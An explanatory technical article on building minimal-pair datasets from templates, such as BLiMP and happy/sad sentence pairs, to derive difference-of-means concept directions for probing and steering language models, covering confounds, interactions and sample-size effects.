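# Minimal-Pair Datasets Built from Templates for Isolating Concept Directions in Language Models

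## What are minimal pairs and concept directions?

A minimal pair is two sentences whose only relevant difference is one chosen property. In "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", that property is the chef's mood. Linguists use such pairs to isolate a single rule of grammar. Researchers who study language models run many pairs through a model, record the numbers it computes along the way, and subtract the average for the sad sentences from the average for the happy ones. They take the resulting vector as the model's direction for happiness. The same method has produced directions for truth, sentiment and grammaticality.

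Many of these pairs come from a template, a fixed sentence pattern such as "a [person] is [mood]", with slots that a script fills from word lists. The text that both members of a pair share, such as "a chef is", is called the frame. Much of the method's appeal is that a template and a list of professions yield hundreds of pairs in seconds. It is harder to know what the vector encodes besides happiness.

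### From two sentences to one vector

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in a large model it is typically a list of several thousand numbers. Suppose that every word in the chef sentences is one token. The activations for "a", "chef" and "is" are the same in both sentences, because they don't depend on later tokens, and the first difference appears at "happy" and "sad". Researchers have to choose the token at which they record the activation, which is called the reading position. In these sentences it has to be the last token, because only its activations differ.

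Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, follow the procedure in a plain form. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, supplied them with a varied list of subjects, which they put into a fixed template ("a person is happy", "a person is sad") to get 100 pairs for each concept, always with the changed word at the end. They recorded the last token's activation at every layer. Write $h_i^+$ for the activation of the happy member of pair $i$ and $h_i^-$ for that of its partner. The pair difference is $h_i^+ - h_i^-$, and the vector is the average over all $N$ pairs:

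$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of the two groups, hence the name difference of means. The two sides of the equation are the same vector, so shuffling the partners within each group doesn't change the result. Pairing affects the result only by determining which sentences go into the groups.

A concept direction is a vector in activation space along which a property such as mood or truth supposedly varies. One estimate of it is the difference of means, which researchers use in two ways.

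One is reading. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from an activation, and a linear probe does so by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up the results. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took the difference of means itself as the weights and named the result a mass-mean probe:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x), \qquad \theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

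The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the activations have first been centred on their mean, a positive sum puts the sentence in one class and a negative sum in the other. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate the two groups. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression misses the truth direction when a second feature varies independently of truth in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts its weights to keep the second feature from interfering, while the difference of means still gives the truth direction.

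The other use is steering, which means adding the direction to a model's activations in order to change its output:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

The hat marks a vector scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the steering. Zeng and colleagues added their vectors at several neighbouring layers while the model generated text. They then showed a second model the steered and unsteered versions in random order and asked it, for example, which was happier. When $\alpha$ was too large, the text became incoherent.

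### Why researchers want pairs

The subtraction doesn't require pairs. One could collect a thousand cheerful texts and a thousand gloomy ones and subtract their average representations. But if the cheerful texts are wedding speeches and the gloomy ones are obituaries, they also differ in topic, style and length, and the resulting vector mixes these differences with mood. A confound is any property other than the concept that differs systematically between the groups. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a collection in which the French texts are disproportionately about men, so that a probe for French could also pick up maleness. Collecting more texts with the same confounds doesn't remove them, and only estimates the same mixture more precisely.

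Matching controls what goes into each group. If the same chefs, nurses and pilots appear in both the happy and the sad sentences, the groups don't differ by profession. Matching is easy in text but hard in other media. To make their image pairs, Zeng and colleagues had to edit each picture towards both moods, with instructions to keep the subject, pose, framing and background the same, and then check every pair by eye.

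A single pair is not enough to isolate a concept, however well matched it is. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, observe that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. Adding the pair "man" and "woman" rules out card rank and the letters k and q as the shared difference. More pairs help as long as they all differ in the intended concept and their other differences vary from pair to pair.

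### What "the model has a direction for happiness" can mean

Park and colleagues distinguish three ideas that people conflate under the term "linear representation". The subspace claim is that the pair differences share a direction. For example, changing "the sad chef" to "the happy chef" moves the activation in the same direction as changing "the sad nurse" to "the happy nurse". The measurement claim is that a linear probe can detect the concept from the activation. The intervention claim is that adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

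One can test the subspace claim by comparing the pair differences with each other. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) compute the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference of the remaining pairs (1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). They tested 46 vision models, so the numbers do not carry over to language models, but the pattern is instructive. For the step from two to three, they found a consistent direction within every kind of picture they tried, including handwritten digits and raised fingers. The direction held up in only 46.9% of the comparisons between different kinds of picture. Whether pair differences "share a direction" therefore depends on which pairs are compared.

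The measurement claim is weaker. As Sonthalia and colleagues note, a probe can separate two groups well even when there is no consistent direction from one to the other. A probe's accuracy also depends heavily on how the concept is worded. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with 62% to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the categories were "my stone" and "your stone" instead.

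A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, so steering needs a separate test. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) stresses this for grammar, and *Line of Sight* (2025) does so for models that process images. Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean probes classified true and false statements about as accurately as other probes, but their directions had more influence on the model's output. Even well-constructed pairs may not produce a vector that steers the model, because subtraction always returns some vector, whether or not there is a direction to find. Zeng and colleagues built pairs for left and right just as they had for happy and sad, but the left-right vectors had at best a minor effect on text.

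Two quite different vectors can also steer a model in similar ways. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), emotion vectors from text had a cosine of only about 0.24 with emotion vectors from photographs in the same model. Adding the text vectors at the image tokens still raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 6.07 on one set of photographs and 4.77 on another, close to what the photograph vectors achieved. A cosine of 0.24 is not negligible, since two random vectors with thousands of entries would usually have a cosine near zero, but it is far below what one would expect if there were a single happiness direction and both methods had found it.

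Steering experiments also often test whether an intervention changes the target concept, but not whether it leaves other concepts unchanged. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, a judge compared the texts for the target concept, and a separate rating measured their fluency. Neither measure would detect that a happier text had also become more formal, for instance.

Park and colleagues proved that the three ideas fit together if angles in activation space are measured so that concepts that can vary independently lie at right angles. But the proof covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, and much probing and steering takes place in earlier layers. The best-known account of why directions should exist, by Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), has the same limit. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, they model text as the product of hidden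 yes-or-no concepts and show that training to predict the next token then pushes the model towards representing each concept as its own direction. Some concepts do not fit this picture. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. They conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

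### From linguists' pairs to activations

Linguists' classic evidence for a rule is a pair of sentences, one good and one bad, with an asterisk on the bad one: "the author laughs", "*the author laugh". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) brought this kind of contrast to neural networks, using pairs made by switching the verb in Wikipedia sentences between singular and plural. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) compared the probabilities of whole sentences, and a model passed if it gave the good sentence a higher probability than the bad one. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 67 contrasts in English, with 1,000 templated pairs for each. GPT-2, then among the stronger models, gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability in 81.5% of pairs,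 while individual people chose it in 88.6%. Warstadt and colleagues warn that probability can stand in for acceptability only if length and vocabulary are controlled.

Critics replied that probability reflects too many things besides grammar. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, list word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge among them. Probability is also an imperfect measure of truth. In Marks and Tegmark's study, a Llama model rated France the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. If probability combines so many factors, it makes sense to look at the activations that produce it.

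Subtracting one vector from another was already a known way to do so. In 2013, researchers working on word vectors noticed that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues report that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Later work applied the subtraction to the activations of language models. Nguyen and Leng recount that activation addition took its steering vector from a single pair of prompts, and contrastive activation addition then averaged the differences over whole datasets of pairs.

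By 2026, researchers had combined the grammar tests with the subtraction. Li and Kim ran BLiMP and similar benchmarks through 25 models, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, and fitted mass-mean probes to the activations. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also reports training probes on BLiMP. This work used the same pairs for a new purpose. Comparing probabilities scores each pair separately, so an accidental difference in one pair spoils only that pair. Averaging over a thousand pairs makes such one-off differences negligible but keeps every difference that recurs, whether or not anyone intended it.

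The happy and sad sentences have the same subject, the same verb and the same number of words, but the direction they give may still contain more than mood. If the template never changes its last slot, every happy sentence ends in "happy" and every sad one in "sad", so the average includes whatever the model computes about those two words as well as what it computes about mood. Zeng and colleagues found that emotion vectors from text also change the mood of generated pictures, with about 95% of the effect of vectors from pictures. The text vectors are therefore very unlikely to hold only the spelling of words like "happy", but they could still hold other things besides mood.

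## How are minimal pairs built from templates?

The template behind the chef sentences has two fixed words, a slot for a profession, and a slot for a mood, and nearly any combination makes sense. Templates for most grammatical contrasts need more careful word choices. A script that filled a longer pattern from a plain word list would produce sentences like "the glacier laughed the spoon", which have several errors at once, so a pair made from them would not isolate the intended contrast.

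### BLiMP's generator

BLiMP, the benchmark of English grammar, has a generator designed to prevent this. Warstadt and colleagues group the benchmark's 67 contrasts, which they call paradigms, into 12 broader phenomena, such as the agreement between a noun and the "that" or "those" before it.

The words come from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, while earlier templated datasets used fewer than 200. The linguists annotated each item with morphological, syntactic and semantic features, such as whether a noun is singular or whether a verb takes an object. These features enforce selectional restrictions, which are a word's requirements on the words it combines with. For example, "explore" needs someone who can explore and something to be explored. The linguists then wrote a template for each paradigm that fixes the order of the phrases in both the acceptable and the unacceptable sentence.

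One published pair is "Craig explored that grocery store" and "*Craig explored that grocery stores". The actual script may order the steps differently, but the logic is roughly this:

1. Draw a verb that takes an object: "explored".
2. Draw a subject and an object that suit the verb: "Craig" and "grocery store".
3. Put a matching "that" before the object. The good sentence is complete.
4. Copy the sentence and replace the noun with its plural. The copy is the bad sentence.

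A companion paradigm keeps the noun and changes the determiner, as in "Some actors buy these gray books" and "*Some actors buy this gray books". Warstadt and colleagues included such companions wherever they could, so that BLiMP tests the same rule of grammar with changes to either word.

Other templates specify less of the sentence. One produces pairs such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "*The truck has ever tipped over", where the second sentence is unacceptable because "ever" needs a negation or something similar to support it. This template can take any verb phrase, so the script picks any verb and adds whatever that verb requires, such as an object or a subordinate clause. The structure therefore varies across pairs, but both sentences in a pair have the same structure because they receive the same verb phrase.

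The script also assigns the labels "good" and "bad", and 20 native speakers in the United States checked them by choosing the better sentence in five pairs from every paradigm, for 6,700 judgments in all. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs. A paradigm stayed in the benchmark only if the majority agreed on at least four of its five pairs, and two paradigms failed. This is good evidence that the labels are right but little evidence about confounds, because a person who judges a handful of pairs won't notice if the good sentence is always shorter across a thousand of them.

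### A template for a change of meaning

The template Zeng and colleagues used for their steering vectors, "a {subject} is {pole}", looks primitive in comparison. A pole is one of the two opposite values of a concept. They used the template for eight concepts: emotion, age, cleanness, chaos, size, distance, left and right, and colour.

They had no annotated vocabulary to rule out sentences like "a fork is sad", so they relied on the language model to pick subjects that fit the concept: teachers and coaches for emotion, ovens and gloves for cleanness, and streets and hospitals for chaos. When the subject in the colour concept was a person, they changed the template to "is dressed in". They also left out the full stop, which would otherwise have been the last token.

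The pairs are less uniform than the template suggests. A flower is "far away" in one sentence and "nearby" in its partner, so two words are replaced by one. For formality and language, the researchers did not use a single changing slot. The formality pairs include "I need to go" and "I gotta go", and the language pairs include "I love apples" and "J'adore des pommes".

In a semantic template of this sort, such as the one for the emotion pairs, the concept always appears with the word that expresses it. This matters for directions and differs from BLiMP, where whether a word is grammatical depends on the words around it. For example, "stores" is wrong after "that" but right after "those". In BLiMP's agreement pairs, the good sentence sometimes has the singular ("this upset child") and sometimes the plural ("those lucky guys"), so plural nouns appear in both good and bad sentences.

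### Something has to differ

No minimal pair can change only the meaning, because a language model computes its activations from the tokens and their order alone. If two inputs are identical, so are their activations at every layer. Even an ambiguous sentence like "she went to the bank" has the same activations whichever meaning is intended, unless earlier text points to money or to a river. To change the meaning, the designer has to change something in the sentence or its context, and there are four kinds of edit that do this.

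Substitution replaces one word with another, such as "happy" with "sad" or "store" with "stores", and keeps the surrounding words and their order the same. Because the word itself changes, the difference at that token contains everything the model has learned about one word and not about the other. The sentences may also differ in length, since one word may be a single token and its replacement three. BLiMP requires both sentences of a pair to have the same length, but measures it in vocabulary entries, so "visit" and "drop by" count as equally long. Warstadt and colleagues report that the resulting differences in word count are generally random across good and bad sentences.

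Inserting or deleting words can separate the concept from a particular word. "A chef is happy" and "a chef is not happy" both contain "happy", so that word no longer distinguishes the groups. But "not" does distinguish them, and it also makes one sentence longer and moves "happy" one position to the right. BLiMP's equal-length rule excludes most such pairs, so the benchmark includes ellipsis, the omission of words that the reader can supply, only in a few special cases where the lengths happen to match.

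Reordering a sentence keeps all of its words but changes their positions. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" use the same words, and their meanings differ only in who chased whom. BLiMP contains pairs like this, such as "Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure?" and "*Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?", and the data files that Warstadt and colleagues published flag the paradigms whose two sentences use identical words. If one records the activation at the last word, however, the chase sentences also differ in word identity, because one ends in "cat" and the other in "dog".

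The remaining option is to change the earlier context and keep the later words the same. In "The cat eats mice" and "*The cats eats mice", everything from "eats" onward is the same, so any difference between the two activations at "eats" must come from the subject. For mood, one could write "The chef won the prize. She is on her way home" and "The chef lost the prize. She is on her way home", and record the activation at "home". The word and its position are the same in both, provided that "won" and "lost" have the same number of tokens. However, the activation at "home" may carry information about winning and losing, and the chef's mood is only one part of that.

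The kind of edit in a pair can depend on which word is examined. "These gray books" and "this gray books" differ by a substitution at "these" and by a changed context at "books". In BLiMP's data files, one flag marks paradigms in which the sentences begin alike and then differ at a critical word, and another marks those in which the beginnings differ and a shared critical word follows. The flags are meant for two ways of comparing probabilities, but researchers can also use the second to find an identical word after the edit.

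### A thousand pairs with one structure

A generator may produce the same pair a thousand times with different words. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, criticize BLiMP for this, along with Zorro, a smaller suite in the same style with a vocabulary suited to children. In four of BLiMP's six subject-verb agreement paradigms, the subject and verb are adjacent. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the verb always agrees with the leftmost noun. A model can therefore solve all six by matching the verb to the first noun, without any notion of a subject.

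To test how well such shortcuts work, they wrote a simple rule for each paradigm. The rules use word order, word endings or the presence of a certain word, but never grammatical structure. They also trained 5-gram models, which predict a word from the four words before it, on the same child-directed speech as BabyBERTa, a small neural language model. One 5-gram model used words and another used parts of speech such as "noun" and "verb". The table gives the average percentage of pairs in which each method picked the good sentence.

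| Method | BLiMP (67 paradigms) | Zorro (23 paradigms) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 60.72% | 78.91% |
| 5-gram model, words | 50.72% | 63.44% |
| 5-gram model, parts of speech | 37.93% | 57.59% |
| Hand-written rules | 84.35% | 93.97% |

The 5-gram results are the weaker half of the evidence. The word-level 5-gram model performs at chance on BLiMP. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on about a third of the paradigms (the paper gives 21 in one place and 23 in another), but BabyBERTa is close to chance on many of them. In the original BLiMP study, a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news reached 61.2%. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that local word combinations are probably not enough to solve the benchmark.

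The hand-written rules are harder to dismiss because they were perfect on 14 paradigms in each suite, and some of them are very simple. Picking the shorter sentence is right for every pair in the paradigm that contrasts "Carlos said that Lori helped him" with "*Carlos said that Lori helped himself". Nine of the BLiMP rules just compare lengths, and another accepts whichever sentence starts with "only". Simple rules can also work on pairs that differ in word order. In one Zorro paradigm, the arguments of the verb trade places, and choosing the sentence that begins with "the" is always right.

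The vocabulary can accidentally introduce a shortcut even when the template looks sound. One BLiMP paradigm contrasts living and lifeless subjects, as in "Danielle visited Irene" and "*The eye visited Irene". People's names take no article, while a lifeless noun usually needs one, so picking the shorter sentence works in about 84% of the pairs.

We can't conclude that language models use these rules. People who knew the answers wrote them, one paradigm at a time, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues claim only that success on the benchmark can't rule out that models work this way. A model that only assigns probabilities isn't given the labels, so it has no way to learn that the shorter sentence is the good one.

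That defence does not apply to concept directions, because the difference of means is computed from the labels. If "himself" occurs only in bad sentences, the average of the bad sentences contains whatever the model computes about "himself", even if no model has discovered a rule based on the word. Researchers can therefore use the critics' list of shortcuts as a list of confounds, sorted by paradigm.

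Combining two paradigms removes some of these confounds. Changing "that" to "who" makes "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad" ungrammatical, and changing "who" to "that" does the same to "Nina has learned who most men sound like". Rejecting every sentence with a question word (such as "who" or "what") solves the first paradigm almost perfectly, and accepting every such sentence solves the second. Neither rule works on the pooled data, because question words appear in both good and bad sentences. GPT-2 was right on 97% of the pairs in the first paradigm but only 56% in the second. People also found the second harder, but they still scored 77%. GPT-2 seems to have favoured "that" in many sentences where "who" was correct, which would have looked like near-perfect knowledge if it had been tested only on the first paradigm.

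### Is the artificiality worth it?

Warstadt and colleagues say they had to generate all of their sentences artificially to get enough unacceptable examples and to fully control what changes between the two sentences in a pair. They concede that the generator occasionally produces implausible sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". But both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so implausibility can't explain why a model gives one of them the higher probability.

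Vázquez Martínez and colleagues are not persuaded, because an odd scene might make a grammatical error more or less noticeable. They cite 2018 work by Sprouse and colleagues in which implausibility may have affected people's judgments even when they only had to choose between two sentences. Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's cancels whatever implausibility adds equally to both, but it does not cancel an interaction between implausibility and the error. Neither side measured the size of that interaction in BLiMP.

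The critics prefer sentences that linguists wrote by hand. Their LI-Adger dataset contains 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, with eight plausible sentences of each type and matched words within each pair. It covers 255 contrasts, nearly four times as many as BLiMP. Its graded ratings show that some textbook contrasts are tiny. People rated the supposedly bad sentence "Sarah accurately counted the change" almost as highly as "Sarah counted the change accurately". But the dataset yields only 2,391 pairs, or about nine per contrast. That may be enough to test whether a model gets each contrast right, but an average over nine pairs still depends a good deal on the particular words in them. The dataset also allows edits that BLiMP avoids, such as the insertion in "*John tried himself to win".

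### Starting from real sentences

Later suites often start with text that people wrote. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark, sorts its predecessors by how their pairs were made. Some translate a BLiMP-style vocabulary and adapt the templates. A Japanese suite uses examples from linguistics publications. SLING, a Mandarin suite, combines templates with sentences from a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with grammatical structure. RuBLiMP itself takes sentences from open text collections and alters them by rule.

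*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) extends the treebank approach to many languages. It uses Universal Dependencies, a collection of 296 treebanks in 168 languages, and UniMorph, a database of inflected word forms. A treebank records which noun is the subject of which verb, along with features such as number. A script can therefore find a sentence with a singular subject, look up the plural form of its verb in UniMorph and swap it in. Each pair has a different frame, taken from an existing sentence.

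Real text has to be cleaned first. MultiBLiMP leaves out treebanks of spoken language, historical varieties and some genres such as technical manuals. For well-documented languages, it also drops very small treebanks, which would have added little except inconsistent annotation. Real text also offers a limited range of examples. Warstadt and colleagues object that changing the verbs in Wikipedia sentences, as Linzen and colleagues did, works for agreement but doesn't extend to other phenomena. Another team used machine translation to turn sentences into another language and back, which produced a wider variety of errors but gave no control over their kind or number.

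Altering real sentences also introduces a confound that templates avoid. The good sentence is always the original, which a model may have seen during training, and the bad one is an altered copy. The pair may therefore contrast familiar with unfamiliar text as well as good with bad grammar. RuBLiMP decontaminated its test data for this kind of reason. In a templated pair, the same script generates both sentences, and it's unlikely that anyone had already written about Craig and that grocery store.

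A language model can write the sentences instead. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) needed pairs for 96 artificial languages they had built to study how models learn grammar. They wrote templates that described only the required structure, and GPT-4o wrote natural English sentences to fit them. Computational grammars converted these sentences into the artificial languages, and a rule then damaged each one in a specified way. For example, in the counterpart of "he likes reading books", a rule gave "reading" the ending of "reads". They discarded invalid items and kept 100 pairs for each of 34 phenomena in every language. When a phenomenon had several templates or rules, they balanced the pairs across them so that no single pattern dominated. Some of the damaged sentences still turned out to be grammatical in their language under a second analysis.

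## What does subtracting the two means cancel, and what does it leave?

If both groups of sentences use the same frames, subtracting their mean activations cancels whatever the frames contribute by themselves. It leaves everything that changes with the label, including differences unrelated to the concept.

### A model of one activation

Let $z$ be $+1$ for a happy sentence and $-1$ for a sad one, and let $x$ stand for the frame, such as "a chef is". We can write the activation at the reading position as

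$$h = b + g(x) + z\,v + z\,u(x)$$

The constant $b$ is the part that all the activations share. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) similarly describes an activation as a component shared by all words plus a component specific to one word. The term $g(x)$ is what the frame contributes whatever the mood, such as the fact that the sentence is about a chef. The vector $v$ is the change that comes with the mood in every frame, and $u(x)$ is an additional change specific to this frame. A sad chef feels sad, while a sad song makes other people feel sad, so replacing "happy" with "sad" may move the activation differently in the two sentences. Statisticians call a term like $u(x)$ an interaction.

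The equation holds regardless of how the language model works. In any frame, $b + g(x)$ is the midpoint between the happy and the sad activation, and $v + u(x)$ is half the difference between them. We define $v$ as the average of this half-difference over all the frames we care about, so $u$ averages to zero over them.

The real assumption is that $u$ is negligible. Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish a strict and a looser version of it. The strict version, additive linearity, requires all pair differences to be the same vector, so $u$ is zero everywhere. The looser version, directional linearity, only requires the pair differences to lie along one line, and their lengths may vary.

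Now suppose that both groups use the same frames, and let a bar mark the average over those frames. Then

$$\mu^+ = b + \bar g + v + \bar u, \qquad \mu^- = b + \bar g - v - \bar u, \qquad \mu^+ - \mu^- = 2(v + \bar u)$$

Subtracting the two means cancels both $b$ and $g$, however large they are. The possible interaction between implausible scenes and grammatical errors in BLiMP is part of $u$, so it remains.

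If the groups use different frames, the frame term no longer cancels:

$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = 2v + (\bar g^+ - \bar g^-) + (\bar u^+ + \bar u^-)$$

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example in which most of the old people in the data are men, so the direction for age also contains gender.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a topic imbalance. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and sorted its instructions into five topics. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed the steering vector as the average for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. With the skewed data, the vector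 had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they removed the topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583. The skewed examples therefore still held enough information about the concept, and the topic component had lowered the score.

### Why one template cannot separate $v$ from $u$

When the frames are matched, subtracting the two means leaves $2(v + \bar u)$, so a researcher who wants $v$ has to assume that $\bar u$ is small. Many datasets provide no way to check this assumption. For instance, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) computes each direction from about 50 pairs, all in the same template, and records the activation at the final token of the prompt.

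If the interaction depends on the template and not on the words in its slots, it is the same vector $u_0$ in every pair, and every pair difference is $2(v + u_0)$. Adding any vector to $v$ and subtracting it from $u_0$ would leave every activation in the dataset unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data how much of the sum is $v$ and how much is $u_0$. Putting new professions in the slot would average out an interaction specific to chefs, but it would not change $u_0$.

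A second template with its own interaction $u_1$ gives a second direction, which differs from the first by $2(u_1 - u_0)$. This difference is the first sign in the data of an interaction. If the interactions of different templates are unrelated, averaging over $k$ templates shrinks their contribution by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$, so a thousand pairs from four templates would only halve it. Adding templates reduces this error, while adding pairs to existing templates hardly helps. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which has a language model write 25 pairs for each concept, accordingly tells it to vary the sentence structure, mixing statements with questions and subjects with objects.

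Some evidence suggests that interactions can be large. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) searched in each context for the direction that most promotes words related to a concept. Directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly at right angles in early layers, and their cosine stayed below 0.2 in later layers. A direction from one context kept only 10% to 40% of its alignment with the concept in another. The paper found these directions by searching for the strongest effect on the output, not by subtracting pairs, so the numbers do not measure $u(x)$ itself.

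Sonthalia and colleagues' work on vision models is a closer match, because its directions come from pair differences. In a CLIP model, which is trained on captioned images, the step from two to three raised fingers had an average cosine of 0.74 with the direction from other pictures of fingers. That finger direction had an average cosine of only 0.23 with the step from two to three in handwritten digits. In language models, the word "not" probably causes a similar interaction for truth.

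### What pairing contributes

The difference of means does not depend on which happy example is paired with which sad one. For instance, (happy chef − sad chef) + (happy nurse − sad nurse) equals (happy chef − sad nurse) + (happy nurse − sad chef). Pairing therefore improves the vector only by matching the two groups, in this case by putting one chef and one nurse in each.

Any one-to-one pairing gives the same average direction. Sonthalia and colleagues, for example, had no true partners for most of their pictures, so they matched each picture to one from the other group to minimize the total distance. Their choice of matching could not affect the result. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead pairs each positive activation with its nearest negative activation, so several positives may share a partner. A negative activation with five partners then counts five times and one without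 a partner drops out, so the result is no longer the plain difference of means.

Matched frames also reduce random error. If a researcher draws the happy and the sad frames independently from the same list of professions, the two averages of $g$ will differ by chance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) derives the size of this effect for a different purpose, comparing the average scores of two systems. With $L$ items per system, using the same items for both lowers the variance of the difference by

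$$\frac{2}{L}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2)$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two systems' scores on one item. The same formula applies to each coordinate of an activation. Since partners share $g(x)$, their covariance is large whenever the frames differ a lot from each other, and the saving is large too.

Pairs also let a researcher look for cases in which the change of mood had an unusual effect, because the difference between true partners is $2(v + u(x))$. If the partners come from different frames, their difference also contains $g(x_i) - g(x_j)$, which may hide the effect of mood completely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows how much pairing can matter. It compares how strongly directions built from different kinds of text would push a model's output on the same test inputs. Measured input by input, the average difference between two kinds was 0.50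 standard deviations. When the same values were treated as two independent samples, it was only 0.08, because the inputs varied much more than the two kinds differed.

### What more pairs can and cannot fix

Two kinds of error remain after the subtraction, and a larger dataset affects them very differently. Two examples with invented numbers show how.

Suppose the happy and sad groups differ by 0.6 along the direction for happiness. The happy sentences are also longer, which separates the groups by 0.8 along a perpendicular direction for length. The difference of means is then $(0.6, 0.8)$, a vector of length 1. Its cosine is 0.6 with happiness and 0.8 with length, so a vector labelled "happiness" is mostly about length. In the model's notation, length is part of $v$ because it changes with the label in every frame, so generating more pairs from the same script would not remove it.

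For the second example, add random noise to each pair, such as the accidental effects of particular word combinations. Suppose that the activations have 4,096 dimensions and that the noise in a pair difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. Averaging over $N$ pairs leaves noise with a typical length of

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{\frac{4096}{N}} = \frac{6.4}{\sqrt{N}}$$

or 0.64 at 100 pairs and 0.064 at 10,000. The table combines the two examples.

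| Pairs | Length of the remaining noise | Cosine with the true difference of means | Cosine with happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.064 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) explicitly states the method's assumption that, across many pairs, the dominant systematic change belongs to the concept and incidental changes average out. The extra length in the example does not average out, because the same side is longer in every pair, so the estimate converges to the wrong vector.

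Noise also makes the difference of means longer, on average, than it would be without noise. In the example, the expected length is about 1.19 at 100 pairs and almost exactly 1 at 10,000. This may explain why, in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the raw difference between the groups shrank as the number of examples grew, even though steering improved.

In practice, the random part seems to become small with relatively few pairs. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 behaviours, such as a preference for immediate rewards, in a Llama 2 model with 4,096 dimensions. For most behaviours, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95. Braun drew the smaller sets from the same 500 pairs, which raises these cosines a little.

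A vector can be stable across samples and still be inaccurate. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors computed from 200 to 500 samples had cosines above 0.99 with each other when the prompts were of the same type. When they kept the samples but changed the type of prompt, for instance by adding an instruction or a few worked examples, the cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

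### In what sense is the difference of means optimal?

Two theorems support using the difference of means, but neither removes this problem. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) look for the single vector that, added to every negative activation, minimizes the average squared distance to its positive partner. That vector is the mean of the pair differences, because the mean of any set of points minimizes the average squared distance to them.

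Their experimental results match the theorem. For each of seven behaviours in a Llama chat model, the difference of means beat all three alternatives. For refusal, its accuracy was 90%, compared with 80% for the weights of a trained classifier and 64% for the direction in which the pair differences varied most. But as Im and Li say, the best vector depends on the dataset. If all the happy sentences are longer than the sad ones, the best vector for turning sad activations into happy ones also makes them more like the activations of longer sentences.

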